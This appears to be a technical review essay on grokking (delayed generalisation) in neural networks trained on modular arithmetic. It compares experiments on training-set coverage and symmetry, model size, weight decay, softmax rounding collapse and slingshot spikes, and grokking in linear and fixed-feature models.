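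Tian and colleagues then split up some of the mirror pairs. Grokking was still incomplete when 70 per cent of the pairs stayed together but clear at 60 per cent. They also tried ordinary random training sets of different sizes, and grokking was incomplete at 40 per cent of the table and clear at 45 per cent. Grokking became clear when the training set covered between about 65 and 70 per cent of unordered pairs in the first experiment, and between 64 and 70 per cent in the second. (They give 68 per cent for one of these values, but counting the pairs gives 70.) Coverage therefore predicts the outcome better than the number of sums does, at least for this network and these settings.

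### Too little information or too little time

The settings matter here because Tian and colleagues report testing the symmetric split only without weight decay, at a dropout rate of 0.1 and for 150,000 steps. The learning rate also fell from 0.001 to 0.0001 during training, which would slow late progress further.

Other experiments suggest that both omissions are important. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) used a random 40 per cent of the sums in the same addition table, the share at which Tian and colleagues saw only incomplete grokking. The table below compares the coverage and outcome of these and earlier runs. All the training sets are random except the symmetric half.

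| Source | Modulus | Ordered pairs in training | Unordered pairs covered | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, symmetric half | 97 | 50% | 50% | 0 | No generalisation in 150,000 steps |
| Tian and colleagues | 97 | 40% | 64% | 0 | Incomplete after 150,000 steps |
| *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* | 97 | 40% | 64% | 0 | Some runs needed over 500,000 steps |
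| *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* | 97 | 40% | 64% | 1 or 2 | All runs generalised within 6,000 steps |
| Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 30% | 51% | 1 | Generalised after about 10,000 steps |
| Manir and Rupa | 97 | 20% | 36% | 1 | Generalised after 32,000 to 80,000 steps |
| Varma and colleagues | 113 | 12% | 23% | 1 | One run generalised after about 18 million steps |

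Nanda and colleagues' network grokked with almost the same coverage as the symmetric half, though on a larger table. Manir and Rupa's networks grokked on the table Tian and colleagues used, with only 36 per cent coverage. About four-fifths of their validation sums had no mirror image in the training set, but the networks still reached 99 per cent accuracy. So neither low coverage nor a lack of mirror images is enough to prevent grokking when there is weight decay.

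Tian and colleagues' incomplete runs at 40 per cent were therefore probably slow rather than permanently stuck. Their own argument about coverage implies that the symmetric half should be even slower. The symmetric runs also showed a faint version of the frequency pattern that Nanda and colleagues found in networks that generalise. Tian and colleagues regard it as a misleading sign of progress, but it could be real progress that was too slow to finish.

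Symmetry may also be an obstacle in itself. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied kernel machines, which predict from similarities between examples, that learned features without gradient descent. For addition modulo 61, they trained on every sum except those of the form a + a, about 98 per cent of the table. Test accuracy was zero. Moving one random sum from the training set to the test set raised it to 98 per cent with one type of kernel, but moving mirror pairs together didn't help. The training set that worked was the smaller one, so too little information can't explain the failure.

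It is unclear whether Transformers have the same problem. When Tian and colleagues kept 70 per cent of the mirror pairs together, grokking was still incomplete, even though about 1,400 pairs had been separated. A second type of kernel recovered more gradually, but it still reached 91 per cent accuracy after 200 random removals, far fewer than 1,400. Symmetry might contribute to the failure at 100 per cent, but slow learning from too few distinct sums better explains the results below that.

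*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) kept only one sum from each mirror pair modulo 53 and trained a two-layer network on half of the remaining sums. Coverage was again about 50 per cent and no test sum had its mirror image in the training set, but the training set was no longer symmetric. The network grokked, but reached only 85 per cent accuracy.

The most informative experiment would be to train Tian and colleagues' Transformer on the symmetric half with a weight decay of 1. It would also be quick, since one of their runs of 150,000 steps takes about 25 minutes. If the network grokked, the earlier failure on the symmetric split could be put down to bad settings for that dataset. If it still failed after millions of steps, there would be a much stronger case that data can prevent grokking at a fixed sample size.

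### How much of the Goldilocks account survives

Liu and colleagues' theory includes a critical data size, about 40 per cent of the sums for the numbers 0 to 9, so the need for enough data doesn't contradict it. The composition of the data matters in their theory too. They counted a + b and b + a as one sum, so they would expect a symmetric half to be less useful than a random one.

The two accounts also do not conflict over a fixed training set of moderate size, where calling the settings secondary is mostly a choice of words. When there is enough data for the task and the regions are misaligned, all four phases are possible in Tian and colleagues' table, and the settings determine which one occurs, as in Truong and colleagues' sweep of weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) goes further and describes weight decay as a threshold for forming the wave structure in two-layer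 networks.

Large training sets limit where the account applies. With enough data, memorisation disappears from the diagram, so the band of good settings no longer has memorisation on one side, and grokking can't lie between comprehension and memorisation. The third and fourth claims of the Goldilocks account therefore apply only to networks trained on too little data to rule out memorisation. The 2022 experiments met this condition but didn't test it by repeating the diagrams with more data.

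The effects of data and settings are also hard to separate in practice. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, whereas Varma and colleagues found that it didn't change the critical dataset size. Both can be right, because Power and colleagues measured what a network achieves within a fixed number of steps, and Varma and colleagues measured what it eventually reaches. When training steps are limited, the amount of data required depends on weight decay.

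Liu and colleagues take grokking as a sign of badly chosen settings, whereas Tian and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has too little training data. More data removed the delay in generalization in Nanda and colleagues' Transformer, and dropout removed it in Liu and colleagues'. Each result fits one interpretation without showing that the other is wrong.

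## Whether there is also a band of model sizes

The 2022 diagrams did not vary network size, so they cannot show whether there is a band of good model sizes. Experiments that do vary it show that a network can be too small to generalise, but they give little evidence that it can be too large.

### Three meanings of capacity

"Capacity" can refer to the number of parameters, the weight norm, or the speed at which the decoder learns.

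The number of parameters limits how much a network can store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured this limit by training small Transformers on random answers. The networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 100,000 parameters could store roughly 12,000 answers modulo 97, more than the whole addition table contains.

Manir and Rupa compared weight norms using the root-mean-square weight when networks grokked. It averaged 0.022 in five networks of width 512 but was 0.0695 in a smaller network of width 256, and they concluded that width sets the threshold. However, the root-mean-square weight measures size per weight. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of parameters gives the total norm, which *Omnigrok* uses, and removes most of the difference.

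| Network | Parameters | Root-mean-square weight at grokking | Total weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP, width 256 | 0.18 million | 0.0695 | 30 |
| Four-layer MLP, width 512, weight decay 0.001 | 1.15 million | 0.0225 | 24 |
| Transformer, width 512, weight decay 1 | 3.25 million | 0.0254 | 46 |
| Transformer, width 512, weight decay 5 | 3.25 million | 0.0160 | 29 |

The parameter counts here are calculated from the layer sizes. They vary eighteenfold, while the total norm varies by less than a factor of two. Each row comes from a single run, so the pattern is only suggestive.

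The decoder's speed can be similar in networks of different sizes. Chou and colleagues measured a fast decoder and a slow encoder in both of their modular addition networks, although the Transformer had nearly seven times as many parameters as the MLP.

### What a band of sizes would predict

Suppose only the network's size changes, while the training set, learning rate, weight decay and training budget stay fixed. If there is a band of sizes, networks below it can't fit the training set, a failure called confusion, and networks above it memorise the training set and never generalise. The lower limit is uncontroversial, because a network with too few parameters can neither store the answers nor represent the rule.

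Failure in large networks wouldn't settle the matter by itself, because the right weight decay might depend on size. A simple model from Verma makes the distinction clearer. Training favours the solution with the lowest sum of training loss ℓ and weight decay λ times complexity ω. There are three candidates: a memorising solution M, a generalising solution G and a collapsed solution C, which is the simplest and fits worst. The generalising solution wins when

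$$\frac{\ell_G-\ell_M}{\omega_M-\omega_G}\;<\;\lambda\;<\;\frac{\ell_C-\ell_G}{\omega_G-\omega_C}$$

Size doesn't appear in this formula, but it could change the losses and complexities and so move both ends of the weight decay range. A large network might then fail at a weight decay that works for a small one but succeed at another. Size would have an upper limit only if the two ends crossed as the network grew, leaving no weight decay that works. The model doesn't include training time, so it can't predict delays.

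### Memorisation in the middle of the range

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, were the first to show grokking as a function of model size. They trained two-layer Transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply at about the size where networks could fit the training set, and then fell again. This pattern, known as double descent, puts the worst networks in the middle of the range of sizes. The weight decay was only 0.00001, too weak to shrink the weights by 1 per cent over the run, so the larger networks didn't need strong regularisation to generalise.

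Davies and colleagues propose that adding parameters has much the same effect as training for longer. If so, a network that memorises would still be too small, which reverses the order of phases that a band of sizes predicts.

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) also varied the amount of data. They trained one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 113, with 15 hidden sizes from 4 to 100 and 11 random seeds for each combination.

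| Training sums | Share of the table | Outcome as hidden size grows from 4 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 20% | Partial learning, then pure memorisation at sizes 24 to 40, then partial generalisation |
| 3,000 | 23% | Partial learning, then weaker generalisation at sizes 28 to 36, then grokking |
| 4,000 or 5,000 | 31% or 39% | Partial learning, then grokking |

Their explanation extends the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues and depends on two effects of increasing a network's size. First, the network can memorise more answers, which they measured by giving networks random answers for the whole table. Second, the critical data size shrinks. A network with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000 training sums to generalise almost perfectly, while one with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000.

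With 2,600 sums, a very small network can't store the whole training set, so it memorises some of it and then may learn part of the rule to reduce the remaining loss. Huang and colleagues call this "progression". A somewhat larger network can store everything but has too little data to favour the rule, so it memorises. They call this "ungrokking", although these networks never generalised. In an even larger network, the critical data size has fallen far enough for generalisation to begin.

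Some of the memorising networks may just have been slow to generalise, as Varma and colleagues' borderline runs were. But extra training could only narrow the band of memorising sizes and couldn't create a new one among the largest networks.

A harder task raises the minimum model size. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition sums with at least as many subtractions that had random answers, which the network could only memorise. Accuracy on unseen additions stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times as large as the one that was enough for addition alone. They reported the best of three runs for each size, so a typical network might need to be larger.

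### Large Transformers that generalise

Song and Ye carried out the most thorough test of model size. They trained two-layer Transformers with widths up to 1,000 (about 32 million parameters) on modular division, using half of the possible pairs as the training set. They set weight decay to 1 and the dropout rate to 0.2, and ran ten seeds for each combination of width and modulus.

As the networks grew, they went from failing to fit the data, to generalising immediately, to generalising after a delay. Of 17,360 runs, 369 reached neither the training nor the validation threshold. Only one run fitted its training set but had not generalised by the end, so with these settings there was essentially no memorisation phase at any size.

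The order of the phases is harder to explain by storage capacity alone. For division modulo 107, a network of width 62 could store roughly 108,000 bits, nearly three times what it needed to memorise its training set, yet it generalised with no delay in at least one of ten seeds. Song and Ye therefore compared the time a network takes to memorise with the time it takes to generalise.

They measured memorisation time on sets of random answers. It was approximately

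$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12\,e^{11.1f}\ \text{epochs}$$

where f is the share of the network's storage that the training set would fill, and an epoch is one pass through that set. Doubling the size of a network that would be half full cuts this time from about 3,100 epochs to about 190. By a separate fit, the same doubling makes generalisation only about twice as fast. Memorisation therefore overtakes generalisation as the network grows, and a delay appears.

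The model size at which the memorisation and generalisation times crossed ranked ten moduli in almost the same order as the size at which grokking began, but was typically about 48 per cent higher. The fitted curves cross again at larger sizes, because memorisation can't take less than a few epochs while the generalisation time keeps falling. Above this second crossing, the formulas again predict immediate generalisation. Song and Ye regard the second crossing as unestablished. Even if it exists, the region above it is comprehension, not memorisation.

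Two details of Song and Ye's method weaken the evidence for the phases themselves. They counted any delay as grokking, however short. They repeated 24 combinations on another machine, and in each one the shortest delay among the seeds was at most 16 epochs, or about 300 steps. Under the 2022 rules, those runs would count as comprehension. They also measured training accuracy with dropout on and validation accuracy with it off. On random answers, measuring training accuracy after each epoch with dropout off made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster, with the largest difference in narrow networks. Some of the small networks that seemed to generalise immediately may therefore have memorised first.

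The model size at which delays become consistent also depends on the amount of training data. With half of the table for division modulo 197, no width produced a delay in all ten seeds. When Song and Ye reduced the training set to 40, 30 and 25 per cent of the table, consistent delays returned, starting at about 760,000, 210,000 and 107,000 parameters respectively.

### Wider networks in the MLP sweep

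The sweep behind Kataria's power law also varied model size, but only across widths of 128, 256 and 512. Of the 384 planned runs, 28 diverged, and 297 of the remaining 356 grokked within 150,000 steps. Most settings had a single seed.

The number of steps needed to generalise was proportional to width to the power −0.27, so doubling the width reduced it by about 17 per cent. But each step of a network twice as wide takes about four times as much computation, so the total computation needed to generalise is about 3.3 times as high.

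Kataria also concludes that wider networks are less sensitive to weight decay, but the fitted equation implies the opposite. The logarithm of the generalisation time includes the terms

$$-0.64\log\lambda\;-\;0.23\,\log H\,\log\lambda$$

where H is the width. More weight decay shortens the delay, and the second term makes this effect stronger as H grows. Kataria reads the corresponding term for the amount of data in the usual way, taking its positive sign to mean that more data makes weight decay matter less.

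Whichever reading is right, the results show no upper limit on size. At every width, nearly all runs grokked when weight decay was at least 1, and failures were common at 0.1. A fourfold range of widths is too narrow to rule out a limit at larger widths.

### Depth, architecture and the range of weight decay

Manir and Rupa also use the term "Goldilocks", but for weight decay. They swept weight decay separately for a four-layer MLP and a one-layer Transformer, both of width 512, using the same fifth of the addition table throughout. They ran each setting with three seeds for up to 400,000 steps.

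| Network | Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| MLP | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| MLP | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,300 |
| MLP | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,300 |
| MLP | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 6 | Training set not fitted |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,700 |
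| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,300 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,300 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

The range is narrow for the MLP, where doubling the best value prevented the network from fitting its training set. For the Transformer it spans at least a factor of 50, and the sweep did not reach an upper edge, since the highest value tested worked.

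The best weight decay for the Transformer was 5,000 times that for the MLP, but the networks used different optimisers. The MLP's learning rate was 30 times higher, and its momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effect of each step by about ten. At these settings, weight decay shrinks the Transformer's weights roughly 17 times as fast as the MLP's.

Four layers are not too many for an MLP to grok, although depth at first seemed to set a limit. With two layers, four of five MLPs grokked, and with four layers, none did. With eight layers, three of five grokked, but those networks were also wider and had skip connections and normalisation. The four-layer networks failed because they never fitted their training sets, so this was confusion rather than memorisation. When Manir and Rupa made the four-layer network wider, cut its weight decay to a quarter and tripled its learning rate, all five seeds grokked.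 The experiment doesn't show which of the three changes helped.

They also report that the gap between Transformers and MLPs nearly vanishes under "matched" settings, meaning that each network had its own optimiser and settings. The average delays over five seeds were 50,800 steps for the Transformer and 45,600 for the MLP, a ratio of 1.11. When each network used the best weight decay from its sweep, the ratio rose to 1.90. They attribute the change to a poor choice of weight decay for the Transformer in the earlier comparison, but the Transformer's average stayed at 50,800 steps. The ratio rose because the MLP's average delay fell to 26,800.

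Parameter count doesn't explain the gap well either. The Transformer had nearly three times as many parameters as the MLP, but their delays were similar in the first comparison.

### A large network that fails

Verma reports the clearest failure of a large network. He trained Transformers with 0.82 million, 19 million and 85 million parameters on addition modulo 97, using weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and ten seeds for each combination. At a weight decay of 1, the smallest model grokked reliably, but the largest had collapsed by epoch 3,000, with all its attention heads producing identical patterns.

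The small model collapsed in the same way only at a weight decay of 10. The large model's failure resembles that of an over-regularised small model rather than memorisation, so it looks more like a drop in the maximum workable weight decay than a limit on model size. All three sizes used a learning rate of 0.001, though larger Transformers often need a lower one. The models also differed in depth, width and number of heads, so the collapse can't be attributed to the number of parameters alone.

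Other experiments don't show a consistent direction for this shift. Truong and colleagues' Transformer of width 128 couldn't fit its training set at a weight decay of 5, while Manir and Rupa's Transformer of width 512 grokked at that value. Both had one layer and the same learning rate, but they trained on different shares of the addition table. If width caused the difference, the larger width raised the edge, whereas the edge moved down in Verma's experiment.

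The weak-decay edge moved little with model size. Over four arithmetic operations and 10,000 epochs, Verma estimated it at 0.0077 for the 0.82-million-parameter Transformer and 0.0128 for the 19-million-parameter one, with overlapping margins of error. Architecture made a larger difference. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, had an edge at 0.0365, well above those of both Transformers, although its 7.7 million parameters put it between them in size.

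Verma also varied the number of attention heads at a fixed width, which changes the number of dimensions per head. Heads with more dimensions became more different from one another during training, up to about 16 dimensions per head. This sweep concerns how heads specialise, so it doesn't locate a border between phases.

### The missing sweep

None of these experiments tests whether a decoder can be too large in the sense the 2022 account requires. Davies, Huang, Song, Kataria and their colleagues all changed the width of the whole network, which both enlarges the decoder and gives the embeddings more dimensions. A benefit from larger embeddings could therefore hide any harm from a larger decoder, or the reverse.

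The existing grids also don't cover the region where an upper limit would appear. Song and Ye varied width together with weight decay, using seven weight decay values from 0 to 3, but they only went up to width 256, and their aim was to find where grokking begins. Pracher and colleagues used a width of 32 throughout their Transformer grid.

A direct test would keep the embedding dimension fixed and vary the decoder's width over several orders of magnitude. The training set would need to be small enough for memorisation, perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the table, and each size would need its own sweep of learning rate and weight decay with several seeds. If a large decoder memorised at one weight decay and generalised at another, the band would only have shifted. If it only memorised at every setting, even after much longer training, there would be an upper limit on size.

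## Grokking without weight decay or without learned embeddings

In the Goldilocks account, a network generalises because something restrains the decoder long enough for the embeddings to become ordered. In the Transformer experiments, that restraint came mostly from weight decay or dropout, and the embeddings were always learned. In later experiments, some networks grokked without any regularisation, and some models grokked even though their features (the quantities they compute from the input) never changed.

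### Slingshots

Power and colleagues had already shown, in a million-step run, that a Transformer can grok division without weight decay. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) investigated why this happens. They trained a two-layer Transformer on modular division using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted its training set by about step 300, but its validation accuracy started to improve only after 100,000 steps.

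During the delay, the last layer went through a repeating cycle in which its weight norm grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm then levelled off. Thilak and colleagues call this cycle a slingshot because the spike seems to fling the weights into a different region. The network's internal features hardly changed while the norm grew but changed quickly at the spike, when validation accuracy also tended to jump.

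Slingshots appeared with Adam and similar optimisers but not with plain gradient descent. Without regularisation, grokking occurred almost only in runs with slingshots. To test this link, Thilak and colleagues raised ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. Slingshots became rarer and grokking came later, and with ε at 10⁻⁵ the network showed neither within 500,000 steps.

That test doesn't establish that slingshots cause grokking, because ε also limits the size of each step. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, Adam moves a weight by half the learning rate with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, but by only a thousandth of the learning rate with ε at 10⁻⁵. The network may have failed to grok because its weights had almost stopped changing.

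### How rounding stops learning

A more basic obstacle lies in the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all of them. Networks usually compute this in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, scored 9, −9 and −9, where the first is right. Standard software subtracts the highest score from all three before taking exponentials, which gives 1, e⁻¹⁸ and e⁻¹⁸. Their sum is 1.00000003, which the computer rounds to 1.

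| Quantity | Exact value | Value in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient on the right answer's score | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient on each wrong answer's score | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Training still lowers the scores of wrong answers but no longer raises the score of the right one. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this failure "softmax collapse" in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They argue that this is why networks so often fail to grok without regularisation.

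Scores get this large because, once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling them all up by the same factor, without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates to the output layers then pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. The scores therefore keep growing until rounding sets the loss to zero.

This fits the idea that the embeddings and decoder compete better than it might seem, because rounding removes the leftover loss that is supposed to order the embeddings.

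### Correcting the softmax

Prieto and colleagues trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising as softmax collapse spread through the training examples. The rise stopped later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. When they trained on 40 per cent of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

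They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

For the scores 9, −9 and −9, this function gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The right answer gets a probability of 98 per cent, and the loss is about 0.02, which is about 650,000 times the exact loss under the ordinary softmax. With this replacement, called StableMax, the MLP grokked on 40 per cent of the table without weight decay, even though its weight norm was growing.

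Another of their methods attacks the growth of the scores directly. It removes from each gradient g the part that points along the weights θ:

$$g_\perp = g-\frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

A Transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps, without memorising first. In an MLP, the method was also faster than training with the best weight decay they found. They conclude that weight decay helps mainly by opposing the growth of the scores, and that the delay in ordinary grokking is the time that growth takes.

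The gradient method is weak evidence that networks can grok without a constraint on their weights, because the method itself constrains the weights. StableMax is stronger evidence because the weight norm can still grow. But StableMax also changes the loss function, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

Barron and colleagues isolated the effect of numerical error by computing the ordinary softmax accurately. Their version never adds the tiny exponentials to 1 before taking the gradient, and it sets the gradient on the right answer's score to minus the sum of the gradients on the other scores. They tested it on a two-layer MLP learning a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard softmax, test accuracy reached 61 per cent at around step 1,250, and then a loss spike cut it to 23 per cent. With the accurate version, test accuracy kept rising to 85 per cent. Correct arithmetic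 alone therefore let generalisation continue, though not to perfect accuracy. The experiment shows little delay in generalisation, however, since test accuracy had already reached 61 per cent by around step 1,250.

### Where slingshots come from

Rounding also causes the slingshots. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) computed only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, leaving the rest of the network in 32-bit, and the spikes disappeared.

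In their explanation, the gradients on the scores normally add up to zero, so the average of the output weights stays constant. During softmax collapse, the correct answer's gradient disappears and only the gradients that lower the wrong answers' scores remain, so the average drifts. The features feeding the output layer then drift the opposite way, each drift strengthens the other, and both grow exponentially.

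Eventually the right answer's lead shrinks for a few training examples, and the gradient from those examples returns at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. By then Adam has adapted to gradients of around 3 × 10⁻⁹, so it moves many output weights by about 4 × 10⁻⁴ in one step, roughly 40 times the usual amount, and the network's accuracy falls back to chance.

The spikes don't have a consistent effect on generalisation. In Liu, Cao and colleagues' modular division runs, test accuracy rose a step with each spike and reached 100 per cent after 500,000 steps. They suggest that the spikes move the network towards solutions that generalise. Barron and colleagues think the effect depends on what else controls the weights, and that spikes only do harm in a network with weight decay. In a network that has no weight decay and normalises its features just before the output layer, each spike enlarges the earlier weights,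 so later steps are proportionally smaller, much as if the experimenter had lowered the learning rate.

Rounding also harms ordinary grokking experiments. On addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, a small Transformer averaged 94 per cent test accuracy with the standard 32-bit softmax and 100 per cent with the accurate one. The scores grow until the right answer leads by about ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 at Adam's usual setting and exceeds the lead of 16.6 at which 32-bit rounding begins. An average of 94 per cent is just below the 95 per cent threshold that Tian and colleagues used for their phase diagrams, so rounding could change the label of a run near that threshold.

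Weight decay is therefore not strictly necessary for grokking, though many networks may still need it in practice. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that plain gradient descent without regularisation would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with the usual classification loss. Squared error avoids this problem because scores that overshoot their targets raise the loss again. This probably explains why Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network could grok without weight decay. However, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in similar conditions.

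### Weights that the training data never touch

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights but not the features, so it has no embeddings to organize. It can still grok, and a model with only two weights is enough to show how.

Suppose the correct answer is always zero, and the model computes ax₁ + bx₂. The only training example is (1, 0), so the training error depends on a and not at all on b. Both weights start at 1. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.001, each step of gradient descent gives

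$$a\leftarrow\bigl(1-\eta(1+\lambda)\bigr)a=0.8999\,a,\qquad b\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,b=0.9999\,b$$

An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of zero. The model gets the training example right after 22 steps. Its answer on the new example (0, 1) is b, which only weight decay can shrink, so the model takes about 23,000 steps to get that example right. Halving the weight decay doubles this time, and without weight decay the model never gets the new example right.

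Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking also happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Their theorem covers any target that the fixed features can represent, given enough examples, sufficiently many more features than examples, and only a little weight decay. Training quickly corrects the part of the weights that affects the answers on the training data. The rest keeps its random starting values until weight decay removes it, so the delay is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, and a small enough λ can make it arbitrarily long. Earlier theories had established parts of this sequence, but this theorem covers early fitting, the long failure to generalize and eventual success together.

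Their main experiments had 100 examples, 1,000 features, η = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴. For these settings, their formulas imply that the model fits within roughly 1,500 steps and needs at least 12,000 to generalise, and the measured times followed the predicted trends. But the test for generalisation was lenient. The average squared size of the target was only 0.001, and a run counted as generalising once its average squared error fell to 0.01, so a model that always answered zero would have passed. The experiment therefore measures how fast random weights shrink more than how well the model learned its target. The theorem avoids this weakness because it holds for any error threshold if there are enough examples.

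Xu, Vardi and Safran also trained a two-layer network in which only the output layer could learn, with 10,000 hidden units fixed at random values. It grokked as well, so a neural network doesn't always need to learn features to grok.

### Kim's weight-decay clock

An exact solution for linear models with momentum comes from Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. Momentum means that each step carries over a share β of the previous one. Kim picks out the directions in weight space that change no training answer but do change answers elsewhere, like b in the example above. Along them only weight decay acts, and the number of steps until their contribution has shrunk from a starting size q₀ to a small size q is approximately

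$$k\approx\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{q_0}{q}$$

With β = 0.9, the wait in the two-weight example falls from about 23,000 steps to about 2,300, because the momentum accumulates the pull of weight decay along with the gradient. If the optimiser applies weight decay separately, as AdamW does, the factor 1 − β disappears. (Kim analysed this separate form for plain momentum and not for AdamW itself.)

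The formula has the same form as the one in *Omnigrok*, where the shrinking quantity is the norm of all the weights. Kim tracks only the part that affects results on unseen examples but not on the training data.

Kim also tested the scaling on modular addition, where the delay grew in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ) raised to the power 1.01; the theory predicts a power of 1. Kim doesn't take this as a full explanation and lists what the theory leaves out, including grokking without weight decay, the learning of new features, the sudden jump in accuracy, and optimisers such as Adam.

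### Delays in linear models without weight decay

Fixed-feature models can also grok without any weight decay if the training data constrain some weights only weakly. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear model to copy another one on random inputs. Let r be the number of input features divided by the number of training examples. When r is just below 1, the examples determine every weight, but some combinations of inputs hardly vary within the training set. Errors in those combinations add little to the training loss, so training corrects them slowly, while they count fully on new data. For a strict accuracy threshold, the delay is approximately

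$$\Delta t\approx\frac{1}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt r)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt r}$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for r = 0.1 and 56,000 for r = 0.9. Above r = 1, some combinations don't appear in the training data, and without weight decay the model never generalises fully.

The jump in accuracy comes from the scoring threshold, as it may have in the teacher–student experiment in *Omnigrok*. If a prediction counts as correct when its squared error is below 0.001, accuracy rises from 25 to 95 per cent as the average squared error on new data falls smoothly from 0.01 to 0.00025. Levi and colleagues describe this as grokking "without understanding".

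This criticism doesn't apply to the classifier in Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, because its answers are either right or wrong. The two groups of points it classifies differ along one direction and have strong noise in all the others. If there are more than half as many noise directions as examples, a large model can almost always use some combination of noise to classify the training set, and it never generalises perfectly. If there are fewer, no such combination exists, and the model eventually relies on the direction that matters. When the ratio of noise directions to examples is just below one half, the noise is almost enough to classify the training set, so the model follows the bad solution for a long time. This delay grows without limit as the ratio approaches one half.

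In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict a new answer from the answers to similar examples. The grokking disappeared when they removed regularisation, the penalty on complexity. The linear case was contrived, with two training points, three irrelevant features, and starting weights of 0.0005 for the useful feature and 0.9 for the irrelevant ones.

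The Gaussian processes grokked from ordinary starting points, but their features weren't entirely fixed. Training adjusts a length scale that determines which examples count as similar, which is a modest form of representation learning. Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay in a small neural network by adding random bits to each input, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. Learning to ignore irrelevant inputs therefore seems to be a common source of late generalisation.

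### Whether this is the same phenomenon

The linear models show that delayed generalisation doesn't require learned embeddings, but not that a network could learn modular addition without suitable features. They may resemble networks trained on modular addition only in the shape of their learning curves.

A linear model for addition modulo 97 could have a separate feature for each of the 9,409 sums. It could represent the whole table and would easily memorise its training set. For a sum outside that set, weight decay would slowly remove the random starting weights, as in the two-weight example, but all 97 answers would then have a score of zero, so the model would do no better than chance. Removing the starting weights is enough for generalisation only if the features already connect each new sum to others with the same answer. The theorem for ridge regression excludes this case through its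 condition on the number of examples, because storing a separate weight for every sum makes the target too complex.

The experimenter can supply suitable features, as Xu, Ni and colleagues did by placing the input numbers on circles, and their network generalised without delay. Otherwise the network has to learn them, and in modular addition the jump from chance to perfect accuracy is still associated with structured features. Nanda and colleagues' Transformer performed at chance or worse when they removed its five frequencies. Prieto and colleagues found that an MLP that grokked with StableMax and no weight decay also concentrated on a few frequencies. They call that result superficial, but it suggests that the structure can form without weight decay.

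The first claim of the Goldilocks account therefore holds in a slightly weaker form. A model needs features that fit the task, but it only has to learn them when the input doesn't already supply them.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanism behind grokking can't be determined from its timing alone, because fading weights, a shrinking norm and growing features all depend on weight decay and so share the 1/(ηλ) scaling. In Kim's test on modular addition, for example, the predicted scaling held almost exactly, even though the theory assumes fixed features and Kim reports that their movement had a measurable effect in that network.

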